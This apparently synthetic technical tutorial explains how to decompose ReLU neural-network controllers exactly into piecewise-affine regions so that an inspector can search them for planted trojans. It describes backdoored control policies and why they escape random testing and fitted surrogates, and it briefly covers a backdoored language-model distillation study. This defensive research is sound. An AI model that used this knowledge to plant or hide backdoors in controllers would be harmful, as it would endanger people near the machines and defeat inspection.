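# Exact piecewise-affine decomposition of ReLU control policies, and its use in looking for trojans

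## ReLU controllers, trojans and the case for an exact description

Exact piecewise-affine decomposition rewrites a neural network controller as a list of linear formulas, each with the inputs it applies to. It works for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The list gives the same action as the network for every input in the chosen range, so an engineer can study the list instead.

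Control engineers already use such lists to prove that a controller is stable or safe. The lists may also help an inspector look for a trojan, or backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted in a controller to appear only under a chosen condition. Trojans are a concern whenever one party trains a controller and another has to rely on it.

### Feedback control

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system's state, x, and uses it to compute an action, u. For a wheeled robot, the state might include its position and heading, and the action might be a speed for each wheel. The action changes the state, and the controller computes the next action from the new measurements. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop.

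The simplest useful rule is u = Kx + c. The matrix K is the gain, which sets how strongly the action responds to the state, and the constant c is the offset. For example, suppose a cart at distance x from its target moves by 0.1u in each time step. With a gain of −2 and no offset, the distance after one step is x + 0.1(−2x) = 0.8x, so it shrinks by a fifth each step. With a gain of +2, the distance after one step is 1.2x, so the cart moves away from its target.

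The same holds with several state variables. If the system moves from x to Ax + Bu in one step, the rule above makes the next state (A + BK)x + Bc. The matrix A + BK determines whether small deviations die out or grow. An engineer who knows the gain and has a model of the system can therefore predict a good deal about its behaviour without running it.

### Why a ReLU controller is piecewise affine

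A ReLU controller is a feedforward network that maps the measured state to an action through layers of ReLU units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). A unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise.

With a single input, the result is a line with bends in it. Consider a controller with two units:

u = 1 − 2·max(0, x + 0.5) + 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

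Below x = −0.5 both units are off and the action is 1. Between −0.5 and 0.5 only the first unit is on, and the formula reduces to u = −2x. Above 0.5 both are on, their slopes cancel, and the action stays at −1. This is a proportional controller with limits on its output, and these three formulas describe it completely. Neighbouring formulas agree where they meet. For example, both give −1 at x = 0.5.

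With two inputs, each bend point becomes a line across the plane, and with more inputs it becomes a flat surface. Units in deeper layers receive signals that earlier units have bent, so their boundaries change direction where they cross earlier ones. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds. The inputs that share one list of on and off units (an activation pattern) therefore form a region with flat sides, where the controller follows one law, u = Kx + c. A function made of such pieces is called piecewise affine (PWA).

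Every ReLU network has an equivalent continuous piecewise-affine (PWA) function. Vincent and Schwager (2022) treat this as well known in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* and present an algorithm that finds the function. Their small example, a randomly initialised network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, has 166 regions. The result does not extend to smooth units such as the SiLU, a common alternative to the ReLU, because they are curved and no finite set of affine functions reproduces them exactly.

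### What a trojan is in a controller

*BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents trained by reinforcement learning, describes a backdoored policy as one that behaves like a clean policy on ordinary inputs and shifts towards a target behaviour on triggered ones. It distinguishes instant triggers, which appear in a single observation, from sequential triggers, which unfold over several steps. A ReLU controller whose only input is the current state has no memory, so the network itself can respond only to instant triggers. It can respond to a pattern over time only if the designer adds past measurements as inputs.

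A trigger set is all the inputs on which a trojan's planted behaviour appears. For a controller with continuous measurements, this is a more useful concept than the sticker or patch of pixels that people tend to picture as the trigger for an image classifier. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set of triggered states and measures the attack's success by how far the action in those states lies from the attacker's chosen action. Continuous actions match the attacker's choice only approximately, so the edge of a trigger set depends on how large a deviation still counts as planted behaviour.

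They call a trojaned policy stealthy if, without the trigger, it earns about as much reward as a clean policy trained by the same algorithm. Two policies can meet this standard and still have different gains almost everywhere, which makes it harder to find the trojan by comparing the suspect controller with a clean one. Rathbun and colleagues showed that the threat extends beyond simulation. They planted a backdoor through a tampered simulator and then triggered it on a real wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision at a crossing.

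Studies differ in where they place the trigger set. Rathbun and colleagues require triggered states to fall outside the set of normal ones. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studies "in-distribution" triggers, which look plausible in the environment but almost never arise there naturally. *BAFFLE* (2022), a study of poisoned training data, gives an example closer to control. Its tasks include three simulated walking and hopping robots with 11 or 17 measurements each, for which the trigger is three velocity readings, all at their median values. Checking each reading against its normal range would not reveal this trigger, because only the combination sets it off.

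### A trojan in a wheeled robot

Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, give the most concrete example of a trojan in a neural network controller. In simulation, a two-wheeled robot of the kind that might check stock in a shop follows a rectangular route and drives to a charging station when it needs power. Its controller receives five numbers (position, heading and the coordinates of its destination) and returns two wheel speeds. The trigger set is a 20 by 20 cm zone around the charger. Inside this zone, one version of the trojan multiplies both wheel speeds by zero, so the robot stops short of the charger, and the other multiplies them by ten, so it lurches forward.

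To an inspector, the trigger is just a small square on a map. It does not depend on the robot's heading or destination, and the robot has good reason to occupy any position inside it.

Younesi and colleagues measure the trojan's activity as the multiplier's average departure from its normal value of one, divided by the range between its smallest and largest intended values. The measure is 0.925 inside the zone and 0.034 outside for the speed-up version, and 0.901 inside and 0.011 outside for the stopping version. The separation is clear in both, but the outside figures represent errors of very different sizes because the ranges differ. In the stopping version the multiplier runs from 0 to 1, so 0.011 means a departure of about 1%. In the speed-up version it runs from 1 to 10, so 0.034 means a departure of about 0.3. The speed-up version's wheel commands outside the zone were therefore off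 by about 30% on average, presumably with most of the error close to the zone's edge.

Younesi and colleagues report a tracking error of 57.84 for the neural controller and 54.82 for the conventional controller it imitates. Both figures come from runs without the trojan, so their closeness shows only that the network is a good copy of the original controller. The claim that the trojan leaves normal driving nearly unchanged depends on the multiplier staying near one, and the stopping version supports this better than the speed-up version does.

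The study has two further limitations here. First, the robot enters the trigger zone every time it recharges, so a test that included a single recharge would have exposed the fault. Younesi and colleagues expect that people would blame a malfunction or a freak accident, but that is a claim about investigators more than about how well the network conceals the trojan. Second, the combined controller is not piecewise affine, because its main part uses SiLU units and it multiplies two network outputs together, which would give curved pieces even if both parts used ReLUs. The study is therefore a good example of a trigger set in a controller's input space, but it does not test exact decomposition.

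### Why testing tends to miss a trigger

Ordinary evaluation tests a controller on states it meets in normal use. Vyas and colleagues trained a clean agent and a backdoored one to cross a grid while avoiding lava. Over 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both scored about 95%. *BAFFLE* found that poisoning a tenth of the training data reduced performance in normal use by an average of 3.4% across four tasks. A developer could easily mistake a loss of that size for variation between training runs.

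An inspector can do better by drawing inputs at random from the whole range the sensors can deliver. How much better depends on how many inputs the trigger restricts. Suppose the domain, meaning the bounded set of inputs under inspection, is a box with n axes, and the trigger covers 0.5% of each. It then fills a share p = 0.005ⁿ of the box. For n = 4 this is 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 6 parts in 10 billion. The chance that N independent uniform samples all miss is

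(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

| Inputs restricted to 0.5% of their range | Share of the box | Chance that a million samples all miss | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1 in 70 billion | 120,000 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 88% | 24 million |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.94% | 4.8 billion |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | over 99.99999% | 190 trillion |

If a million samples all miss the trigger set, an inspector can say with 95% confidence that the set fills less than about 3 millionths of the box. The four-input trigger in the table is about 4,800 times smaller than this limit.

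Only the restricted inputs count in this calculation. A trigger that restricts three readings and leaves fourteen free is as easy to hit as one in a three-input controller. The robot's charging zone is easier to hit because it restricts only two inputs. On an assumed floor of 4 by 4 metres, it covers 5% of each axis, or 1/400 of the area, so about 1,200 random samples would give a 95% chance of landing in it. Random sampling is therefore a sensible first check that takes little compute, but it fails against triggers that are narrow in four or more inputs at once.

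Even if a sample hits the trigger, the inspector can recognise the odd action among several billion others only with some idea of what it should have been. Closed-loop test runs cover few states because a working controller keeps steering the system back to the same ones. They may visit a charger many times and never go near a rare combination of speed and angle.

### Why fitted surrogates miss it too

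A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the network. Most surrogates are fitted, meaning they are trained on examples of what the network does. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced a well-known method of this type called VIPER. It runs the policy, records the states visited and the action the network takes in each, and gives more weight to states where a bad action would lose a lot of reward. It then fits a decision tree to the weighted examples, runs the tree to collect more states, labels them with the network's actions, and repeats. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect reward on a version of Pong.

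A trigger that does not come up during these runs contributes no examples, and the weighting cannot emphasize states that are absent from the data. This does little harm in Bastani and colleagues' work, because they verify the tree and then use it as the controller, so a trojan that fails to carry over to the tree is gone. It matters much more to an inspector who studies the tree but leaves the original network in charge, because a clean tree gives no information about the trigger.

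Fitted surrogates also disagree with their originals for reasons unrelated to trojans. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that methods like VIPER favour high reward over agreement with the original policy. On one StarCraft II task, the success rate of VIPER's explanations dropped to about 40%. Even a surrogate that disagreed with the network on only 1% of the box would not be good enough here, because the region of disagreement would be 16 million times the size of the four-input trigger above. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, note that how to measure the quality of such an approximation is an open problem.

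Recent evidence from language models mostly supports this. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse requests that contained a trigger, which they did 99 to 100% of the time. Student models trained on text sampled from these teachers refused about 1% of triggered requests, barely more than before training. But when students learned to match the teacher's full output probabilities on ordinary instructions, the rate reached 85.5% in one case, although no student had seen an example of the backdoor. A trojan can evidently leave traces in a model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger. Language models are very different from wheel controllers, so it would be unwise to count on such traces in a controller, or to rule them out.

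### What an exact surrogate offers

An exact surrogate is computed from the network's own weights, without any fitting, and lists every region in the domain with the law that holds there. Several groups have developed versions of this idea. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, convert a network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers to explain its predictions. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a decision tree whose branches test weighted sums of the inputs can give the same output as a ReLU network for any input. Chang and colleagues built equivalent trees for controllers that choose from a fixed set of actions, and found that safety checks ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network in one small benchmark and twice as fast in another.

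The list is useful to an inspector because it contains any planted behaviour that lies in the domain, however small the region it occupies. A region that fills a billionth of the box gets an entry with its own gain and offset, just as a large region does.

An inspector who limits the domain to normal operating states will exclude the kind of trigger that Rathbun and colleagues study. Starting from everything the sensors could report is safer, although it produces a longer list of affine pieces.

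Whether the exercise is worth the effort depends first on whether anyone can finish listing the regions. Vincent and Schwager note that a few hundred units can already produce between 100,000 and a million of them.

The second is whether a trojan stands out among the entries. A trigger set may spread over many regions, or occupy only a corner of one that looks ordinary. Continuity helps the inspector somewhat, because a ReLU controller cannot jump from one action to another. If the action has to change by 2 units within a distance of 0.01, the gain must be at least 200 somewhere in between, which might be conspicuous in a controller whose other gains are 2 or 3. But a trojan that changes the action gradually over a wide area does not need such a large gain.

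## Computing the control law and boundaries of one region

Before listing every region, an inspector computes one by starting from a single state, finding the control law that applies there, and working out the region around it where the same law holds. This needs only matrix multiplication and linear programming, but the result is exact only if every step from measurement to action is piecewise affine.

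### Checking that the controller converts

A network is piecewise affine if all its activation functions are, whether or not they are ReLUs. *On the Piecewise Affine Representation of Neural Networks* (2019), a master's thesis, starts from this fact and gives an early conversion algorithm. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) allows any unit with one slope for positive inputs and another for the rest, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an algorithm for networks that mix ReLUs with clipping units, which hold a value between two limits. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, can also be written with ReLUs, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b).

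Batch normalisation and layer normalisation need different treatment. Batch normalisation rescales signals using averages collected during training. As Wei and colleagues note, those averages stay fixed in the finished network, so the rescaling is affine. Layer normalisation divides signals by their current spread, which changes with the state, so its output is a curved function of the state.

| Part of the controller | Piecewise affine? | What an inspector can do |
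|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, clipping, max-pooling | Yes | Convert it directly |
| Convolution, residual connection, finished batch normalisation | Yes | Treat it as a matrix and a constant |
| tanh on the final output only | No | Decompose everything before it, then apply the tanh |
| Product of two network outputs | No | Decompose each ReLU network alone |
| tanh, SiLU or layer normalisation in the hidden layers | No | Stop, or settle for an approximation |

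A tanh on the output is fairly easy to work around because it is invertible, meaning that each output comes from exactly one input. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes a robot policy of this type. Its network produces a number s for the forward speed, and the robot then drives at

v = 0.11 × (tanh(s) + 1)

so the speed always lies between 0 and 0.22. If the layers that produce s use only ReLUs, an inspector can decompose s exactly. Questions about speed then become questions about s. For example, the speed exceeds 0.2 exactly when s exceeds 1.15.

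If s responds to the state with gain K, the speed responds with gain 0.11 × (1 − tanh²(s)) × K. This is 0.11K at s = 0 but only about 0.001K at s = 3, so a large gain before the tanh may have almost no effect on the robot. The policy draws s at random around a centre that the network computes, and the decomposition describes only this centre.

The robot controller described by Younesi and colleagues cannot be decomposed exactly as a whole, because its main network uses SiLU units. But its trojan is a separate ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units, so an inspector could decompose that network alone and see exactly where its multiplier differs from one. Exact decomposition would be impossible if the attackers had instead trained the same behaviour into the main network.

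### Scaling and actuator limits

The network file rarely contains the whole policy that runs on the machine. The surrounding code usually rescales the measurements before passing them to the network and limits the action that the network outputs.

Suppose the code subtracts a typical value m from the measurements and divides each one by its usual spread. With the spreads on the diagonal of a matrix S, the network receives S⁻¹(x − m). A law with gain K and offset c in the network's units then becomes

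u = KS⁻¹x + (c − KS⁻¹m)

in physical units. If a velocity reading has a spread of 0.1, a gain of 2 inside the network is a gain of 20 on the real measurement. An inspector who skips this step may rank the gains in the wrong order.

Some code replaces a heading angle with its sine and cosine, which are not piecewise-affine functions of the angle. An inspector can treat the sine and cosine as two separate inputs and decompose the policy in terms of them. However, their squares must add up to 1, so most combinations in the domain can never occur, and some of the listed regions will be unreachable.

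Actuator limits are easier, since clipping an action between u_min and u_max takes two extra ReLU units:

u_min + max(0, u − u_min) − max(0, u − u_max)

Leaving out the actuator limits would produce a list with large gains where the actuator has already reached its limit and does not respond. A limit on how fast the action may change depends on the previous action, so the previous action has to be added as an input.

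### From one state to a control law

Suppose the network has weight matrices W₁ to W_L and bias vectors b₁ to b_L, with ReLUs after every layer except the last. The inspector picks a state, runs it through the network, and records the activation pattern, with 1 for each ReLU unit that is on and 0 for each that is off.

For each hidden layer ℓ, the inspector puts that layer's ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D_ℓ. As long as the pattern holds, multiplying by D_ℓ has the same effect as the ReLUs. (For leaky ReLUs, the smaller slope replaces the zero.) The inspector can therefore carry a whole affine law through the network instead of a single state:

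G₁ = W₁ and g₁ = b₁

G_ℓ = W_ℓ D_ℓ₋₁ G_ℓ₋₁ and g_ℓ = W_ℓ D_ℓ₋₁ g_ℓ₋₁ + b_ℓ

At each layer, G_ℓ x + g_ℓ gives the numbers that enter the units. At the last layer it gives the action, so K = G_L and c = g_L. Written out in full, the gain is

K = W_L D_L₋₁ W_L₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states as a theorem that each pattern has one such law.

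For a controller with n inputs, the calculation takes about as much work as running the network n + 1 times. To check the result, the inspector can confirm that Kx + c equals the network's output at the starting state, apart from rounding error. If any unit's input is exactly zero at that state, the state may lie on a boundary between regions, and the inspector should try a nearby state instead.

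### Finding the boundaries

The law holds as long as no unit switches. For unit j in layer ℓ, this means row j of G_ℓ x + g_ℓ must be at least zero if the unit is on, and at most zero if it is off. Each condition defines a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The region is the set of states in the domain that satisfy all these conditions. It can include its boundaries because, as Vincent and Schwager explain, a unit whose input is zero outputs zero whether it is treated as on or off.

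The half-spaces for deeper layers depend on which earlier units are on, so an inspector cannot in general reuse them in another region.

Most of the half-spaces are redundant, meaning that the others already imply them. A network with five inputs and 128 hidden units gives 128 half-spaces, plus ten for the sides of a box-shaped domain. But Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d facets on average, whatever its width or depth. For five inputs, that is an average of at most ten. In the networks they trained with four inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units, regions had an average of 7.85 facets out of a possible 64.

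An inspector who starts from an ordinary operating state should expect a region with more facets than average, because regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d facets in Gaines and Bi's tests on three datasets. Their proof also assumes that the weights contain no exact coincidences, such as those that make boundaries parallel. This holds almost surely for weights that come from random starting values, but an attacker can set weights by hand, and the two units that encode an actuator limit have parallel boundaries by design. The 2d figure is therefore useful for estimating the workload but not for testing a suspect network.

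To find the facets, the inspector writes every condition in the form aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, scales each aᵢ to length 1, and solves a small linear program for each:

maximise aᵢ·x subject to aₖ·x ≤ bₖ for every k other than i

If the maximum is no greater than bᵢ, the inspector can delete the condition because the others already enforce it. If the maximum is greater, the condition marks a facet. Vincent and Schwager stress that the inspector must remove duplicate conditions before running this test. Otherwise each copy can make the other look redundant, and deleting both removes a real boundary. Recording which units the deleted copies came from is useful because they may all switch together when the state moves into the next region.

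To test a condition, Gaines and Bi loosen it by 1, from bᵢ to bᵢ + 1, instead of removing it. This makes the result less sensitive to rounding errors.

Vincent and Schwager speed up the search for redundant conditions by first fitting a box around the region. Any half-space that contains the whole box must be redundant, and they found that this test can identify up to 90% of the redundant conditions. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a geometry program called QHull, which takes a point inside the region and finds all the facets and corners at once. They argue that this is faster than testing units one by one whenever the network has fewer inputs than units in a layer. That claim seems too strong for controllers with more inputs, because by their worst-case formula the work for 128 half-spaces grows from about 16,000 steps with four inputs to 34 billion with ten.

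Finally, the inspector should check that the region has any volume. A linear program can find the largest ball that fits inside it:

maximise r subject to aᵢ·x + r ≤ bᵢ for every i

Yarbrough and colleagues discard a region if its Chebyshev radius, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it, is below a small tolerance, because a set with no thickness is only part of a boundary. In a search for trojans, this tolerance should be barely above rounding error. A larger one would discard narrow regions, and a trigger that restricts one measurement very tightly could lie in one of them.

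### A worked example

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to do by hand. The network has two inputs, x and y, and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has two hidden layers of three units and no constants. If h₁ is the output of unit 1, and so on, the network works as follows:

- Units 1, 2 and 3 receive x, y and −y.
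- Units 4, 5 and 6 receive −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂ and h₃.
- The output is h₄ − h₅ + h₆.

At the state x = 1, y = 2, the first three units receive 1, 2 and −2, so the first two are on and the third is off. Unit 4 then receives −1 + 2 − 0 = 1, unit 5 receives 2 and unit 6 receives 0, so units 4 and 5 are on and unit 6 is off. The activation pattern is 110110.

With this pattern, h₁ = x, h₂ = y and h₃ = 0. Unit 4 therefore receives y − x, unit 5 receives y, and unit 6 receives 0. The output is (y − x) − y = −x. In matrix form, the gain is K = (−1, 0) and the offset is 0. At the starting state, this formula gives −1, which matches the network's output.

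The six units give these conditions:

| Unit | State | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | x ≥ 0 | Facet |
| 2 | on | y ≥ 0 | Redundant |
| 3 | off | −y ≤ 0 | Duplicate of unit 2 |
| 4 | on | y − x ≥ 0 | Facet |
| 5 | on | y ≥ 0 | Duplicate of unit 2 |
| 6 | off | 0 ≤ 0 | Always true |

Removing the duplicates leaves the three conditions x ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≥ 0. The first two imply the third, so the linear program for y ≥ 0 shows that it is redundant. The region is the wedge where x > 0 and y > x, and two of the six units are enough to describe it.

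Repeating the calculation from other states gives seven patterns in total:

| Pattern | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x |

### Six definitions of a region

The number of regions in this network is less obvious because it depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in the research literature, and several of them give different counts even for this small example.

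| Name | What counts as one region | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region with full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest possible division into convex polyhedra, each with one law | 4 |
| Open connected region | The largest open, connected set with one law | 3 |
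| Closed connected region | The largest closed, connected set with one law | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs that follow one law, connected or not | 3 |

The count falls from 7 to 5 because two of the patterns occur only on half-lines. It then falls to 4 because the output is −y in three neighbouring pieces, which can be merged into two convex polyhedra but not one. If regions do not have to be convex, the three pieces form one region, and the count is 3. The open connected, closed connected and affine definitions give the same count here, but Stargalla and colleagues give another function with 9, 8 and 7 regions respectively.

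An inspector should enumerate proper activation regions, because each is a single convex polyhedron whose activation pattern is enough to compute its law and boundaries. Leaving out the half-lines loses nothing, because the network's output is continuous. For example, on the half-line where x > 0 and y = 0, the output is 0, which matches the law −y that holds on either side. A trojan therefore cannot change the output on a set without volume unless it also affects the neighboring regions.

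Yarbrough and colleagues define their regions as open and connected, and Wei and colleagues define theirs as the largest connected sets on which the network is affine. But both programs separate regions by activation pattern, so the published counts can be higher than these definitions would give, though the resulting lists are still exact.

### Merging pieces with the same law

The number of activation regions depends on how the network implements its policy as well as on the policy itself. In the example, unit 1 switches at x = 0 in the lower half of the plane, but unit 4 is off on both sides, so the switch has no effect and the output is −y throughout. Training can leave many boundaries like this. An attacker could also add pairs of units that cancel, which would increase the number of regions without changing any action.

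For this reason, an inspector should report open connected regions after the enumeration. These are found by merging pieces that have the same gain and offset and share a facet, since touching only at a corner is not enough. Stargalla and colleagues point out that an earlier algorithm by Wang merged any touching pieces with the same law, and so did not produce the regions it was meant to count.

The affine-region definition goes further and puts all inputs with the same law into one region, however far apart they are. This would be a poor choice for finding trojans. Suppose a vehicle normally drives at full speed when its target is far away, and a trojan makes it drive at full speed near one particular doorway. Both places have a gain of zero and the same offset, so this definition would merge them into one large, ordinary-looking entry. The patch near the doorway keeps its own entry if we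 use open connected regions, provided that regions with other laws surround it. Closed connected regions are also risky, because a zero-volume slice can join two otherwise separate patches.

Continuity simplifies the comparison because two neighbouring laws must agree everywhere on the facet between them. Their gains can therefore differ only in the direction perpendicular to that facet. In the example, the gain changes from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) across the line y = x, and the difference, (1, −1), is perpendicular to that line. If two neighbours have equal gains, their offsets must also be equal. A neighbouring pair that breaks either rule indicates an error in the calculation.

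Computed gains are rarely identical to the last digit, so merging pieces requires a tolerance. If each piece is compared only with the previous one, small differences can add up until the first and last pieces in a group have very different laws. Comparing every new piece with one fixed law for the whole group avoids this.

Merging also discards information, because a merged region no longer has a single activation pattern that shows which units produce its law. The merged region may not be convex. For example, the one for −y covers 225 degrees around the origin, so no single list of half-spaces can describe it. Finding the largest ball that fits inside such a region takes more than one linear program, and the largest ball in any of its pieces may be smaller. The inspector should therefore keep the original pieces and their patterns alongside the merged list.

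## What explicit model predictive control offers as a reference

Computing a region's gain exactly does not show whether the gain is reasonable, but explicit model predictive control (explicit MPC) sometimes can. It takes a model of the system, an objective function and limits, and computes the best action for every state. The result is a PWA law, the same form as a decomposed ReLU controller, so an inspector can compare the two directly.

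### How model predictive control works

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each action by planning ahead. At every time step, the controller measures the state and uses a model to predict the effects of different sequences of actions. It finds the lowest-cost sequence that respects the limits, applies only the first action, and replans at the next step. The number of steps in each plan is the horizon. The cost is usually a weighted sum of the squared actions and the state's squared deviations from its target.

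Replanning at every step may take too long on a small chip or in a fast system. Explicit MPC does the planning in advance for all states and stores the answers. According to MathWorks' software documentation page *Explicit MPC*, the running controller only has to find the region that contains the current state, look up that region's constants and evaluate an affine formula.

*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) gave an algorithm for computing such a law when the system is linear and has limits on its states and actions. It showed that with a quadratic cost the law is continuous and piecewise linear, which in this literature allows each piece to have an offset.

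### Why the law is piecewise affine

The model gives every predicted state as a linear function of the current state x and the planned actions. For example, the state after two steps is A²x + ABu₀ + Bu₁. Substituting these formulas into the cost and the limits removes the predicted states and leaves only the plan, U, which stacks all the planned actions. After a shift of variables, z = U + H⁻¹Fᵀx, the problem becomes

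minimise ½zᵀHz subject to Gz ≤ w + Sx

The matrices H and F come from the model and the cost weights, and each row of G, w and S expresses one limit. If every action has a positive cost, each state has at most one best plan, and it has none if no plan satisfies all the limits.

A limit is active if the best plan goes right up to it. Suppose we already know which limits are active at some state, and let G_a, w_a and S_a be their rows. These limits now hold as equations and we can ignore the rest, so the best plan satisfies

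Hz + G_aᵀλ = 0 and G_a z = w_a + S_a x

Here λ contains one number for each active limit, called its multiplier, which measures how fast the cost would fall if someone relaxed that limit. Solving the two equations gives

λ = −(G_a H⁻¹G_aᵀ)⁻¹(w_a + S_a x)

z = −H⁻¹G_aᵀλ

Both are affine in x. Subtracting H⁻¹Fᵀx from z gives the plan, whose first action is the control law u = Kx + c.

This law is correct wherever our choice of active limits is correct. That requires the plan to respect all the other limits and every multiplier to be nonnegative, since a negative multiplier means that moving away from its limit would lower the objective. Because z and λ are affine in x, each of these inequalities defines a half-space, and the intersection of the half-spaces is a polyhedron called a critical region. Repeating the calculation for every possible set of active limits gives the whole law.

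Xu, Lou and colleagues (2025) set out this derivation in *Error-Free Approximation of Explicit Linear MPC Through Lattice Piecewise Affine Expression* and note that the inverse exists only if the rows of G_a are linearly independent. If they are not, keeping as many independent rows as possible is enough.

The set of active limits plays the same role here as the activation pattern in a ReLU network. A limit has a physical meaning, such as the top speed of a motor, while a hidden unit usually has no known physical meaning.

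### The smallest example

Consider a cart whose position x changes to x + u in one step, where the action u must lie between −1 and 1. The horizon is one step, and the cost is the square of the next position plus the square of the action:

(x + u)² + u² = 2u² + 2xu + x²

When neither limit is active, the cost is lowest where its slope, 4u + 2x, is zero, so u = −x/2. This satisfies both limits when x is between −2 and 2.

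If the upper limit is active, u = 1. The multiplier is then −4 − 2x, which is non-negative only when x ≤ −2. By symmetry, u = −1 when x ≥ 2. Both limits cannot be active at once, so the law has three regions. It is −x/2 clipped to the range from −1 to 1, and a network with two ReLU units reproduces it exactly:

u = 1 − max(0, x/2 + 1) + max(0, x/2 − 1)

| Active limit | Law | Where it holds | First unit | Second unit |
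|---|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 1 | u = 1 | x ≤ −2 | off | off |
| None | u = −x/2 | −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | on | off |
| u ≥ −1 | u = −1 | x ≥ 2 | on | on |

Here the activation patterns match the sets of active limits one to one. A trained network would rarely match them this closely, but the table shows how a good reference can explain a gain. The gain is zero above x = 2 because the motor has reached its limit. If a network had a gain of zero around x = 0.5, no limit in the specification would explain it.

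The reference also depends on the specification. If the controller plans two steps ahead with the same cost at each step, the gain near the target changes from −0.5 to −0.6, and the law reaches its limits at x = ±5/3 instead of ±2. As the horizon grows, the gain approaches about −0.618. An inspector who assumes the wrong horizon would therefore find small differences across many states, even in a controller with no trojan.

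The two-step plan also produces more regions than laws. For x between 5/3 and 3, only the first action is at its limit. Above 3, the second planned action is also at its limit. These are different critical regions, but the first action is −1 in both, and the controller never applies the second. With the mirror images and the middle piece, there are five critical regions, which merge into three for the action applied to the cart. An inspector should merge the reference's regions in this way before comparing it with a network.

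### From a control law to a ReLU network

Any continuous PWA law on a bounded domain can be written as a ReLU network. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, prove this for explicit MPC and give sizes for the networks. They split each component of the action into the difference of two convex PWA functions. A convex PWA function is the pointwise maximum of several affine functions, so a network can compute it by taking one maximum after another.

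For a control law with n inputs and m actions, the construction uses 2m networks with n + 1 units in each layer. Each network needs at most as many hidden layers as there are regions in the convex function it represents. The theorem assumes inputs between 0 and 1 and non-negative outputs, but rescaling by invertible affine maps extends it to other ranges.

These sizes are sufficient but often larger than necessary. The clipped law equals max(1, x/2) minus max(0, x/2 + 1), and each term has two regions. Karg and Lucia's construction would therefore use two networks, each with two layers of two units, for a total of eight units, although two units are enough.

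In explicit model predictive control, networks are of interest mainly because they save memory. With two inputs and four actions, a table of regions needs 12 numbers for each distinct law and three for each distinct boundary. A network with ten layers of ten units needs 1,064 numbers. A table of that size could hold at most 88 laws, even if it stored no boundaries. But according to a bound that Karg and Lucia quote, some choice of weights gives a network of this size at least 2 × 10¹⁴ regions. This makes inspection harder, because decomposing a small network may produce an enormous list of regions.

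Ferlez and Shoukry (2019), in *AReN*, choose a network's size without first computing the MPC law. They write the law as a maximum of minimums of affine functions, which ReLUs can compute, so they only need an upper bound on the number of affine pieces. They get this bound by searching for combinations of constraints that could be active together. One solver generates a combination, a linear program tests it against a simplified version of the conditions above, and each failure rules out further combinations. The simplified test accepts every combination that actually occurs, but it may also accept some that never do.

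For the clipped law, this method shows that either limit can be active alone but not both together. It therefore gives the exact count of three pieces, whereas counting every subset of the two limits would give four. In Ferlez and Shoukry's experiments, the estimates were about a tenth of the number of subsets. The largest estimate, over 300,000 pieces for a system with 100 states, took less than an hour and a half on an ordinary computer. The number of states hardly matters because the test involves only the limits.

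If a supplier claims that a network implements a particular MPC law exactly, an inspector can check the claim against this estimate. Within the MPC law's domain, the merged list should have no more distinct laws than the estimate. A longer list would disprove the claim, but it would not suggest a trojan, because a network that only approximates the MPC law may have many extra pieces.

### From a control law to an optimisation problem

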